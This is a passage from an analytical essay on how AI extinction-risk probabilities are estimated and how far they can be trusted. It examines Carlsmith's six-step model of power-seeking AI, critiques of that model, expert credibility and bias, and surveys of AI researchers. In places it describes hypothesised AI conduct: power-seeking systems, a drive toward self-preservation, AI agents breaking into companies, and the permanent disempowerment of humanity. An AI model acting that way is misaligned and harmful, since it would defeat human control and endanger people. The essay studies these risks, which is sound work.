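Real risks are rarely so tidy, but asteroid impacts come close. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the curve to impacts larger than any they have seen. They also need to know how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Data from nuclear weapons tests, plus some physics, tell them roughly what it would take to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. If impacts above that threshold happen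 *r* times a year on average, the chance of at least one in *T* years is:

1 − e^(−*rT*)

For small risks this is almost the same as *r* × *T*. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid more than ten kilometers wide at about 1 in 1.5 million for an average century. For the present century it is below 1 in 150 million, because astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids of that size and none is on course to hit. (Freitas-Groff enters these as yearly figures, a slip that makes his asteroid risk a hundred times too high, though it hardly affects his overall range.)

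A long record is much less useful without the physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal uses a dataset of over 13,000 terrorist attacks across 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, so attacks become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. Extending this trend to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will exterminate humanity in the next 50 years. The blogger doesn't believe this number, and it isn't credible, because the trend holds over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation needs another seven. A slight downward bend would make the probability at least a thousand times smaller.

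Freitas-Groff includes a similar extrapolation for biological terrorism alone, which gives a probability of 0.056% over 50 years. That is almost 200,000 times the figure for all terrorism, even though biological terrorism is only one kind, so at least one of the two figures must be badly wrong.

The record of AI incidents is far smaller than that of terrorism. When Freitas-Groff fitted curves to a database of AI incidents, the estimated probability of 8 billion deaths was higher for a single year than for all AI companies since 1982 combined. He calls this a fluke of the fit and tells readers to be very skeptical of the whole exercise. Even a better record would cover only existing systems.

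Some researchers have tried to supply a theory for part of the problem. Several forecasts of when AGI will arrive assume that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, and then estimate how much that is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much more tenuous than those behind the asteroid estimate. They also point out that such forecasts don't address loss of control.

A reader who commented on their essay also pointed out that asteroids approach the Earth whatever people do, so scientists can calculate the risk if nobody intervenes and consider deflection separately. AI has no such baseline, because without human activity there would be no AI. The companies that make it more capable also try to make it controllable, because a product that ignores its users is a bad product. Even for asteroids, as titotal observes, nobody has good data on whether humanity would manage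 to deflect one. With AI, a forecaster mostly has to predict the human response. The third premise therefore looks correct.

### Judgment without a formula

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard as a separate source of evidence. They argue that people often can't explain how they reach an intuitive conclusion, and that calling a probability "subjective" excuses them from trying, but that the intuition must still be based on something. They read the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found speculation anyone might produce, for example that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and kill everyone by accident.

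There is also reason to expect such guesses to be very inaccurate. titotal compares them with guesses about the population of Tanzania. Someone who knows nothing about Tanzania still knows that it has fewer people than a billion and more than a microstate, which limits how wrong the guess can be. The probability of a rare disaster has no comparable lower limit. It could be one in a hundred or one in a trillion, and everyday experience doesn't help to tell which.

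Trying to avoid overconfidence can make an estimate less accurate. The blogger imagines a man who knows little about volcanoes and has to estimate the chance of a supereruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Some p(doom) figures may have been reached this way, although the same reasoning would stop a person who thinks doom is nearly certain from saying so.

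Estimating a risk requires judgment even with a good model, because the model may be wrong. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake and the risk is really one in a thousand. The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the guess about the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom making this point and conclude that anyone who tries to account for such mistakes will end up guessing.

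They are right that a judgment based on weak evidence is itself weak. But weak evidence is different from none, and they accept that past breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative insight. The fourth premise is therefore a stronger objection to precise estimates than to having any opinion about the risk. Someone could reasonably believe that AI is more likely than an asteroid to end humanity this century and still be unable to say whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

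### Carlsmith's six steps

A forecaster can also divide the question into smaller ones and use whatever evidence is available for each. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Carlsmith estimates the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This is broader than extinction because it includes a permanent loss of control.

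Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or hacking), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He makes each step's probability conditional on all the earlier steps, so he can multiply the probabilities.

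In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters the same questions, and Carlsmith reported their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table gives both sets of answers with the running product after each step.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
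| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
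| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's arithmetic is correct. The probabilities of the first four steps multiply to 13.5%, and the last two lower the result to about 5%. He says he would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't follow these steps. In May 2022 he raised the total to over 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps.

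He gives reasons for every number but derives none of them. The numbers are still judgments in the sense of the fourth premise, though about narrower questions. He gives step 3 only 40% because testing might reveal most problems before release, and because training hard against visible power-seeking might work well. He thinks step 4 is more likely than not because some developers will be reckless and others will feel pressure to keep up. On step 5, he observes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from ending human power. On step 6, he admits that he hasn't thought about it very much.

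Errors in the individual steps can still multiply into a large error in the result. If all six steps had a probability of 90%, the product would be 53%, and at 30% each it would be 0.07%. A threefold difference in every step makes a 729-fold difference in the product. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Titotal argues more generally that when people multiply several quantities with independent errors, the results tend to spread over orders of magnitude.

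### Does splitting the question bias the answer?

Carlsmith discusses a worry that Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single step a probability near 100%, so every extra step lowers the product. They also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they underestimate how closely the later steps are connected to them.

In a famous example that titotal recounts, the statistician Nate Silver in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages on the way to the Republican nomination, and multiplied these to get 2%. Trump won the nomination. One unlikely event proves little, but Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low. His most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than expected, and so should have well over a 50% chance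 of surviving the fifth.

The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI is hard to control, in which case each of six steps toward disaster has a 90% chance, or easy to control, in which case each has a 10% chance. Her average for any single step is 50%, and six of those multiply to 1.6%. But the right answer is:

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

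She would also reach that result by multiplying if she raised her probability for each later step as the earlier ones came true. The method is valid, but making these adjustments properly is difficult.

The superforecasters may have had this problem. Their median estimates for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, but their direct estimate for all six together was 1%. The gap could also arise because the median of a product usually differs from the product of the medians.

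To test whether using six steps had lowered his estimate, Carlsmith merged them into three, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, whereas one would expect a higher figure if the extra steps had been lowering it. He concedes that the test is weak, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps. He also rewrote the argument in terms of survival instead of disaster, but he did this by subtracting each probability from 100%, so it was bound to give the same result.

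Another objection is that disaster may not require a chain of events. The forecaster Eli Lifland argues in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith asks how humanity might fall into catastrophe, when he could have asked how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Soares, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk above 77%, has made a similar complaint. If six things each have a 70% chance of happening, the probability of disaster is 12% if disaster requires all six, but 88% if safety does.

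In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith answers that assessing a claim without breaking it into parts can hide how many things must go wrong together for it to be true. Both sides have a point, and probability theory can't decide between them. The answer depends on whether one uncontrolled system is enough for disaster or people would get several chances to correct their mistakes, which is a question about AI and the institutions around it.

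### When the inputs are uncertain

Carlsmith's 5% is a product of single best guesses. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Bates examined what happens when those inputs are uncertain. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed AGI is built and set no deadline. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. Asked directly for that probability, the respondents gave 23.2% on average.

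Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer for each question separately, then multiplied the answers together. The geometric mean of the results, which gives small values much more influence than an ordinary average does, was 1.6%. Just over half the results were below 3%, while about one in 20 were 50% or more.

The median falls well below the mean because low and high answers don't cancel out when probabilities are multiplied. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves that total unchanged. One very low answer is therefore enough to make a simulation's total risk low, however high the other answers are.

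This is a real effect, but it doesn't show that the risk is 1.6%. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The geometric mean is between 4% and 5%, but her probability of disaster is the ordinary average, 10%, and she should bet on that figure. When the inputs are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so uncertainty alone can't lower the average risk. The ordinary mean in Bates's simulations was just under 10%, which was lower than the earlier 18.7% only because he had calculated that figure by averaging odds instead of probabilities. The geometric mean is also sensitive to a few optimists. It rose to about 7% when Bates removed outlying responses, including the lowest tenth.

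He acknowledges that the method breaks down if the inputs are correlated, and they very likely are. Someone who believes that AI is easy to align will probably also believe that it is easy to contain, but the simulations combine one person's optimistic estimates with another's pessimistic ones. He also had only Carlsmith's model of the risk to work with. His most useful conclusion, which doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure, is that if humanity is probably in either a low-risk world or a very high-risk one, finding out which is worth more than refining the average.

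### What the steps are good for

Breaking the probability into steps doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because each step still requires judgment, but it does make the judgments easier to criticize. The totals, 5% for Carlsmith and 1% for the superforecasters, don't show where they disagree. For the first three steps, the product of the superforecasters' probabilities is 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three, it is 0.5% against his 25%. The superforecasters expect dangerous systems and strong reasons to build them, but think people will stop the damage long before it becomes total.

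Part of that difference is over what counts as an existential catastrophe, rather than over forecasting. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that a permanent loss of human power would be one. Data about AI can't settle that question. Carlsmith regards it as largely ethical, and sees little reason to defer to forecasters on it.

Bates found a similar pattern among his respondents. Experts and non-experts mostly agreed until the question of whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity. On that question, the experts averaged 76% and the whole group 57%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) doesn't give an overall probability. It turns Carlsmith's premises into separate claims, such as that some AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones and that some of those systems will seek power. Researchers can look for evidence on each claim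 now, years before anyone could check a forecast for 2070.

People can also update one step of an estimate without changing the others. In 2021, Carlsmith gave the first two steps a combined probability of 52%. A reader in 2026 who considers both practically certain and keeps his other four numbers gets about 10%. Using the superforecasters' numbers for those four steps instead gives 0.3%.

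## Who counts as an expert, and how bias is judged

Every probability in Carlsmith's table is somebody's judgment, so readers who can't assess the steps themselves have to decide whose judgment to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined that problem in *Experts* (2001). He imagines a novice listening to two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other, and asks whether the novice can have good reasons to believe one over the other while remaining a novice. He lists five kinds of evidence that could help:

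- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- credentials, and ratings by people able to judge expertise
- interests and biases
- track record

Goldman thinks track record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence for judging experts. But it is unclear how far success on short-term questions carries over to extinction, so judgments about who is an expert on extinction risk have to rely mostly on the other four.

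Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and how leading researchers interpret it, even if her own conclusions are wrong. Many people are experts on AI extinction in the weaker sense, but nobody can yet show that they are one in the stronger sense, because the main question is still open.

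### What each group knows

No group of candidates covers all six of Carlsmith's steps.

| Group | What its members know | What they usually lack | Steps they help with most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | how AI systems learn and where present methods fail | familiarity with research on AI safety | 1 |
| Safety researchers | the arguments about control, and experiments on misbehaving models | distance from a community that already takes the danger seriously | 3 and 4 |
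| Laboratory staff | unreleased models, company plans, what colleagues say in private | independence from their employer | 1 to 3 |
| Superforecasters | how to weigh mixed evidence and avoid common errors | technical depth, and a record on long-range questions | combining the steps |
| Specialists in biology, war or computer security | how hard it is to kill very large numbers of people or seize infrastructure | knowledge of what future AI could do | 4 and 5 |

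The 2022 tournament recruited both subject experts and superforecasters because each had "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. But hardly anyone who gives a public p(doom) belongs to the last group in the table. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, emphasizes this. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he sees little reason to think that people at the labs have broad expertise outside their technical work. He complains that those who warn of doom know nothing about how war works, although they are in effect predicting a war between humans and machines. He also says he has never seen one of them explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone.

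Several specialists in the relevant fields are less alarmed. Michael Vermeer studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND, a research organization. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he calls pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom. He and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible routes to extinction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), they could not rule extinction out, but found that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on a computer and works on AI for protein design, wrote an essay answering an economist's warnings about AI-made superviruses. Belshaw recommends the essay in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any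 time soon* because of Wilke's background.

Computer security specialists are harder to classify. Hall (2026) interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Dinaburg regards the AI break-ins of 2026 as ordinary security incidents, but he won't predict the future and admits that alignment looks harder than his own job. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less reassuring, saying that if 10,000 AI agents work together with enough motivation, they will eventually find a way in.

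If the question were only about today's AI, I would side with the specialists. But virologists know from experience how hard it is for people to make a virus that kills everyone, and most extinction scenarios involve a system that is much better at virology than people are. Any attacker would still face some obstacles, such as reaching isolated populations, but neither virologists nor AI researchers know how many of the others would remain.

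Marcus's point also applies to optimists. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz quote the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who worries far more about a virus escaping from a lab than about an AI escaping from one and says "it is no contest". His comparison depends partly on judging the risk from viruses, which is outside his field.

### Arguments and credentials

Novices usually can't check an expert's technical premises, but Goldman suggests they can still observe how experts answer each other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating. This warning lends some support to Pinker's refusal to debate Alexander in public.

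Disputes about AI risk are more open to novices than most, because many of the premises aren't technical. Anyone can form a view on whether companies racing each other will cut corners. Readers can also check Marcus's complaint about the missing explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares do describe in their book how an AI might wipe out humanity, but Marcus finds that part unconvincing. Readers can compare the scenario with his objections without knowing how to train a model.

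Credentials show that other experts judged someone competent, so they are only as relevant as the field that awards them. Hinton's Nobel Prize is excellent evidence that he understands neural networks but very little evidence that he can forecast wars or epidemics. Coxon has far weaker credentials. Ball finds it odd that a "junior researcher" of 27 set off the debate, while Marcus calls it absurd to describe Coxon as entry-level after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. But Coxon's main claim was about what his colleagues believe, so the fact that he worked with them matters more than his seniority.

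### When ten experts count as one

A long list of worried experts looks like strong evidence. How strong it is depends on whether they reached their views separately.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert then tells her that it would be. She believes an expert would say this 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, so her odds double to 2 to 9, or 18%. If ten experts say it and each worked it out independently, her odds double ten times:

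(1/9) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 114 to 1, or about 99%

If the other nine are only repeating what they read in the first expert's book, her odds should double once, and she should stay at 18%. If the ten fall into three groups that each rely on a separate source, she should end up at 47%.

Goldman proves that this holds even when the followers don't always follow. Suppose Y agrees with X only 40% of the time. Y's agreement still adds nothing if Y would have been just as likely to agree when X was wrong. For a hypothesis H, it counts as extra evidence only if:

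P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Two researchers who read the same book can therefore still count as more than one source if they check its reasoning and would have some chance of noticing a mistake.

Hubinger's reply to Coxon in September 2026 was good confirmation of what people at Anthropic believe. It was much weaker confirmation that AI is dangerous, because the two had worked at the same company and probably knew many of the same arguments. Hinton is a more independent source, because he became worried only after decades of work on neural networks. However, his comment that month was a response to an interviewer who had cited Hubinger's figure.

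Critics repeat each other too. Shendruk quotes Narayanan and Kapoor to support her case against p(doom). A writer at Talking Points Memo agrees with Marcus that the doomers are ignorant of other fields, but admits to knowing less about the subject than Marcus does. By Goldman's test, that endorsement adds almost nothing to what Marcus already said.

### Reasons the estimates may be too high

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world. Colleagues then reinforce that belief, and someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear that it will do terrible harm. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way for safety researchers to show commitment to the cause.

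Selection alone can have a large effect. If 100 of 1,000 researchers are very worried about AI, and those 100 are nine times as likely as the rest to go into safety research, half of all safety researchers will be very worried before any of them has studied the problem. This doesn't make them wrong, but it means that a high level of worry among safety researchers is weak evidence that studying the problem makes people worried.

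Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about forecasters. Forecasting overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many people in the movement treat extinction risks as a priority, and someone who worries about AI may take up forecasting for that reason. The argument is stronger against some forecasters than others. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the subject experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters, who gave the lower estimates.

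Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. One bias that could matter here is fear of the unfamiliar. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

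Money can bias experts without making them lie. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits and 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Drug companies benefit when a study finds their product safe and effective. An AI company that warns about its own product would have to benefit by persuading investors that anything so dangerous must be enormously powerful. Marcus thinks this happens, and writes that venture capitalists invest billions more whenever someone warns that AI will kill everyone. Investment did grow along with the warnings, but so did the companies' revenue and their models' abilities, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed.

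Late in September 2026, reporters obtained a leaked copy of Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, which warned of "existential risks to humanity". A Los Angeles Times columnist suggested three possible motives. The company may have thought it prudent to mention fears that its chief executive had already voiced. It may also have been "doom-bragging" about the power of its technology, or trying to distract investors from an operating loss of over $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. Prudence seems the most likely motive, because American companies that sell shares have to disclose material risks and investors can sue them for leaving one out. For the same reason, the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is.

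The timing of the warnings looks convenient for AI companies. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that they returned just as the companies were preparing to go public, but also that the concern is old and helped motivate many of the labs' founders. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, years before AI companies had chatbots to sell. Hall says no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's post. Coxon's assurance that his post was "not a marketing stunt", quoted in The Washington Times (2026), is weaker evidence, because a marketer would also say that.

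Deliberate deception is therefore a poor explanation for most of the warnings. It is harder to rule out that people sincerely hold a belief that suits their employer, and would have examined it more critically if it didn't. That would be a reason to give their estimates less weight, but it wouldn't show that the risk is small.

### Reasons the estimates may be too low

Commercial interest more often leads people to play down a danger. Huang, who estimated the risk at zero, sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, compared AI companies that dismiss the risk to tobacco companies that lied about lung cancer and oil companies that lied about the climate. Turner puts the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at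 one in three. Companies do sometimes deny real dangers, but they also deny imaginary ones, so a denial is not evidence of a cover-up.

Employees of AI labs may hold back from discussing the risks to protect their careers. Ball recounts that Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, public statements from the labs understate what people there believe. People who build AI for a living are also under pressure to doubt that their work has a good chance of killing everyone, because the thought is unpleasant.

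Outside the labs, people may reject a warning because it sounds absurd or because they dislike whoever gave it. The Talking Points Memo writer noticed left-leaning critics of AI immediately dismissing Coxon's post as another industry attempt to scare people. He shares their distrust of the industry but thinks this response fits their existing assumptions too easily.

### What a resignation is evidence of

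Others had left labs with warnings before Coxon did. Doyle mentions Hinton and Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and resigned in 2024. Someone who gives up a well-paid job over a danger probably believes in it, so a resignation is good evidence of sincerity and counts against the charge that such warnings are marketing.

A resignation is much weaker evidence about the danger itself. In a company of 5,000 people, if only one in 500 thinks disaster is likely, ten people might still resign over it. The other 4,990 have no reason to announce that everything seems fine and they are staying. Staying doesn't show a lack of concern either, since Hubinger agreed with Coxon and kept his job.

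A resignation would be stronger evidence if the person leaving had seen something that outsiders hadn't. According to Hall, Coxon told *Wired* that incidents such as OpenAI's models breaking into the AI company Hugging Face in July had helped spur him to speak out, though he stressed that the problem was broader. That break-in was already public, so readers can judge for themselves how relevant it is to extinction risk. Marcus draws roughly the right distinction in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao, the other from someone* (2026). He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will soon be able to do, but finds him a plausible witness to how people in the labs think.

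### Looking for bias in one direction

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only the reasons why estimates might be too high. They acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons for this less persuasive and deliberately leave them out. In their view, the people who use high estimates to argue for policies that restrict freedom have to justify their numbers and answer concerns about upward bias. They would want the same scrutiny of low estimates if anyone ever used those to argue for restrictions.

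This rule is fair in a debate about a particular law, where someone who cites a 10% risk in favor of banning a technology should be able to defend that number, but it is a bad way to find out how large the risk is. Suppose a group's median estimate is 4%, and that selection has doubled it while fear of ridicule has halved it. A critic who looks only for upward bias will correct it to 2%, even though the two biases cancel out.

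Narayanan and Kapoor also go further than their rule allows when they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. This is also a claim about the risk, so they need to defend it against biases that would make the danger look smaller. The first reader to comment on their essay asked how they could be so confident of it if uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument.

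### Field's survey of 111 experts

Experts may also disagree because skeptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* while on an AI safety fellowship at Cambridge. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

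Participants rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, then their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. In one, participants see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the other, participants see advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and they think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

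The clusters are only tendencies. Of those who answered, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be overstated and still deserve attention.

Many participants did not know basic ideas in AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would still tend to seek some of the same things, such as survival. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that misbehaving AI can always be switched off (correlation −0.30) and less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (−0.23). Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

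The evidence for this is weak. A correlation of −0.30 means that familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers, and it barely correlated with whether people thought researchers should be concerned. The safety researchers came mostly from Field's own fellowship, and their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, so apparently only seven of them answered those questions.

A correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and worrying about AI cannot show which came first. Learning about the concept may make people worry, or worried people may read about it. People may also pick up the term and the worry from the same colleagues, in which case knowing the term partly measures membership in a community. Similarly, people who know a lot of astrological terms are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology.

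In Field's data, however, participants who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced statistical tool, were also more likely to say that AI that outperforms humans is too far off to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). By the same reasoning, a skeptic could conclude that people worry because they don't know enough machine learning.

The survey included an experiment that could have helped separate cause from effect. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI, then asked for their views again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so he could have detected only a large effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for years of familiarity with a subject.

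## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of question wording

A novice who can't tell which expert to trust can consult a survey of many. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with Katja Grace leading each survey. When Grace replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, the 2024 results were still "coming soon", so the figures people quote date from October 2023.

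The survey shows what AI researchers believed less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and many of them have presumably changed their minds since.

### The 2023 survey

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the method in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which a journal published in revised form in October 2025. They gathered the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and found working email addresses for 18,459. Of these, 2,778 (15%) took part. Each could claim $50 for the survey, which took a median of 16 minutes. The team had first tested the invitation on two small groups, offering the reward to only one, and extended the offer to everyone when that group responded at a much higher rate.

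The survey had two kinds of question about extinction. In the first, all respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The термin "high-level machine intelligence" meant machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Later, each respondent answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or deadline they specified.

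| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

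On the last question, one respondent in ten gave 25% or more.

In the first row, the mean (16.2%) is about three times the median (5%) because many people answered far above 5%, while nobody could answer below 0%. If the 53% who answered below 10% averaged 2%, the other 47% must have averaged about 32%. A journalist could honestly report either the median or the mean as the average researcher's estimate.

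A small shift in opinion can also move the median from one round number to the next, because people tend to answer in round numbers. On the first question, at most 3% of respondents answered between 5% and 10%. The second question's median is twice as high, but the share of respondents who gave 10% or more is only four percentage points higher.

### A top worry and a probability

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London (UCL) ran in the summer of 2024. The team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from people who had written AI papers in an online archive, and received 4,260 usable responses, or 4.3% of the invitations. The paper's reported response rate of 7.6% is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey.

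One of their questions was the open-ended "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%. In a public account of the survey titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answered, "Our survey suggests not".

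The UCL result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents split about evenly over whether the risk was at least 10%, because people can think a risk is substantial and still worry more about something else. A computer vision researcher might see a 10% chance that AI will eventually wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, probably not before 2080, but be nearly certain that fake videos will distort her country's next election. In the AI Impacts survey, she would be among the 47% who gave 10% or more. In the UCL survey, her answer would be counted under misinformation, and she would be among the roughly 97% who didn't name existential risk. Both results would hold if, out of every 100 researchers, 47 gave at least 10% and only three of those 47 worried about existential risk most.

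AI Impacts found the same pattern in its own survey. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven possible harms deserved, 86% expressed substantial or extreme concern about false information, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals did not make the top five. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The UCL respondents were similarly positive, with 87% believing that AI's benefits at least balance its risks.

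The 3.4% also depends on how finely the UCL team divided the answers. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. AI Impacts had combined disempowerment with extinction. Together with the 3.4%, these categories account for at most 12%, since some answers may fall into more than one. That would be larger than any single category, but combining the kinds of misuse in the same way gives nearly 25%.

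People tend to answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so few may mention a risk that many take seriously. Rethink Priorities describes a poll in which the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. Only about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI.

The answers can't show that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence, as O'Donovan and colleagues conclude, because the question was about people's top worry. Their conclusion also fits poorly with their finding that 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed.

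Their survey still raises doubt about the AI Impacts numbers. A 10% chance of everyone dying amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, and someone who fully believed in it might be expected to worry about little else. Few researchers named this risk, which suggests that many of the 10% answers were loosely held and given because someone asked for a number. This is only weak evidence, since people often worry less about a huge risk decades away than about a modest problem they see every week.

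### Non-response, funding and other objections

With a response rate of 15%, AI Impacts might mainly have reached people who were already worried. Suppose a share *p* of all the researchers invited would give 10% or more, and that they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. Then:

2*p* / (2*p* + 1 − *p*) = 0.47, so *p* ≈ 0.31

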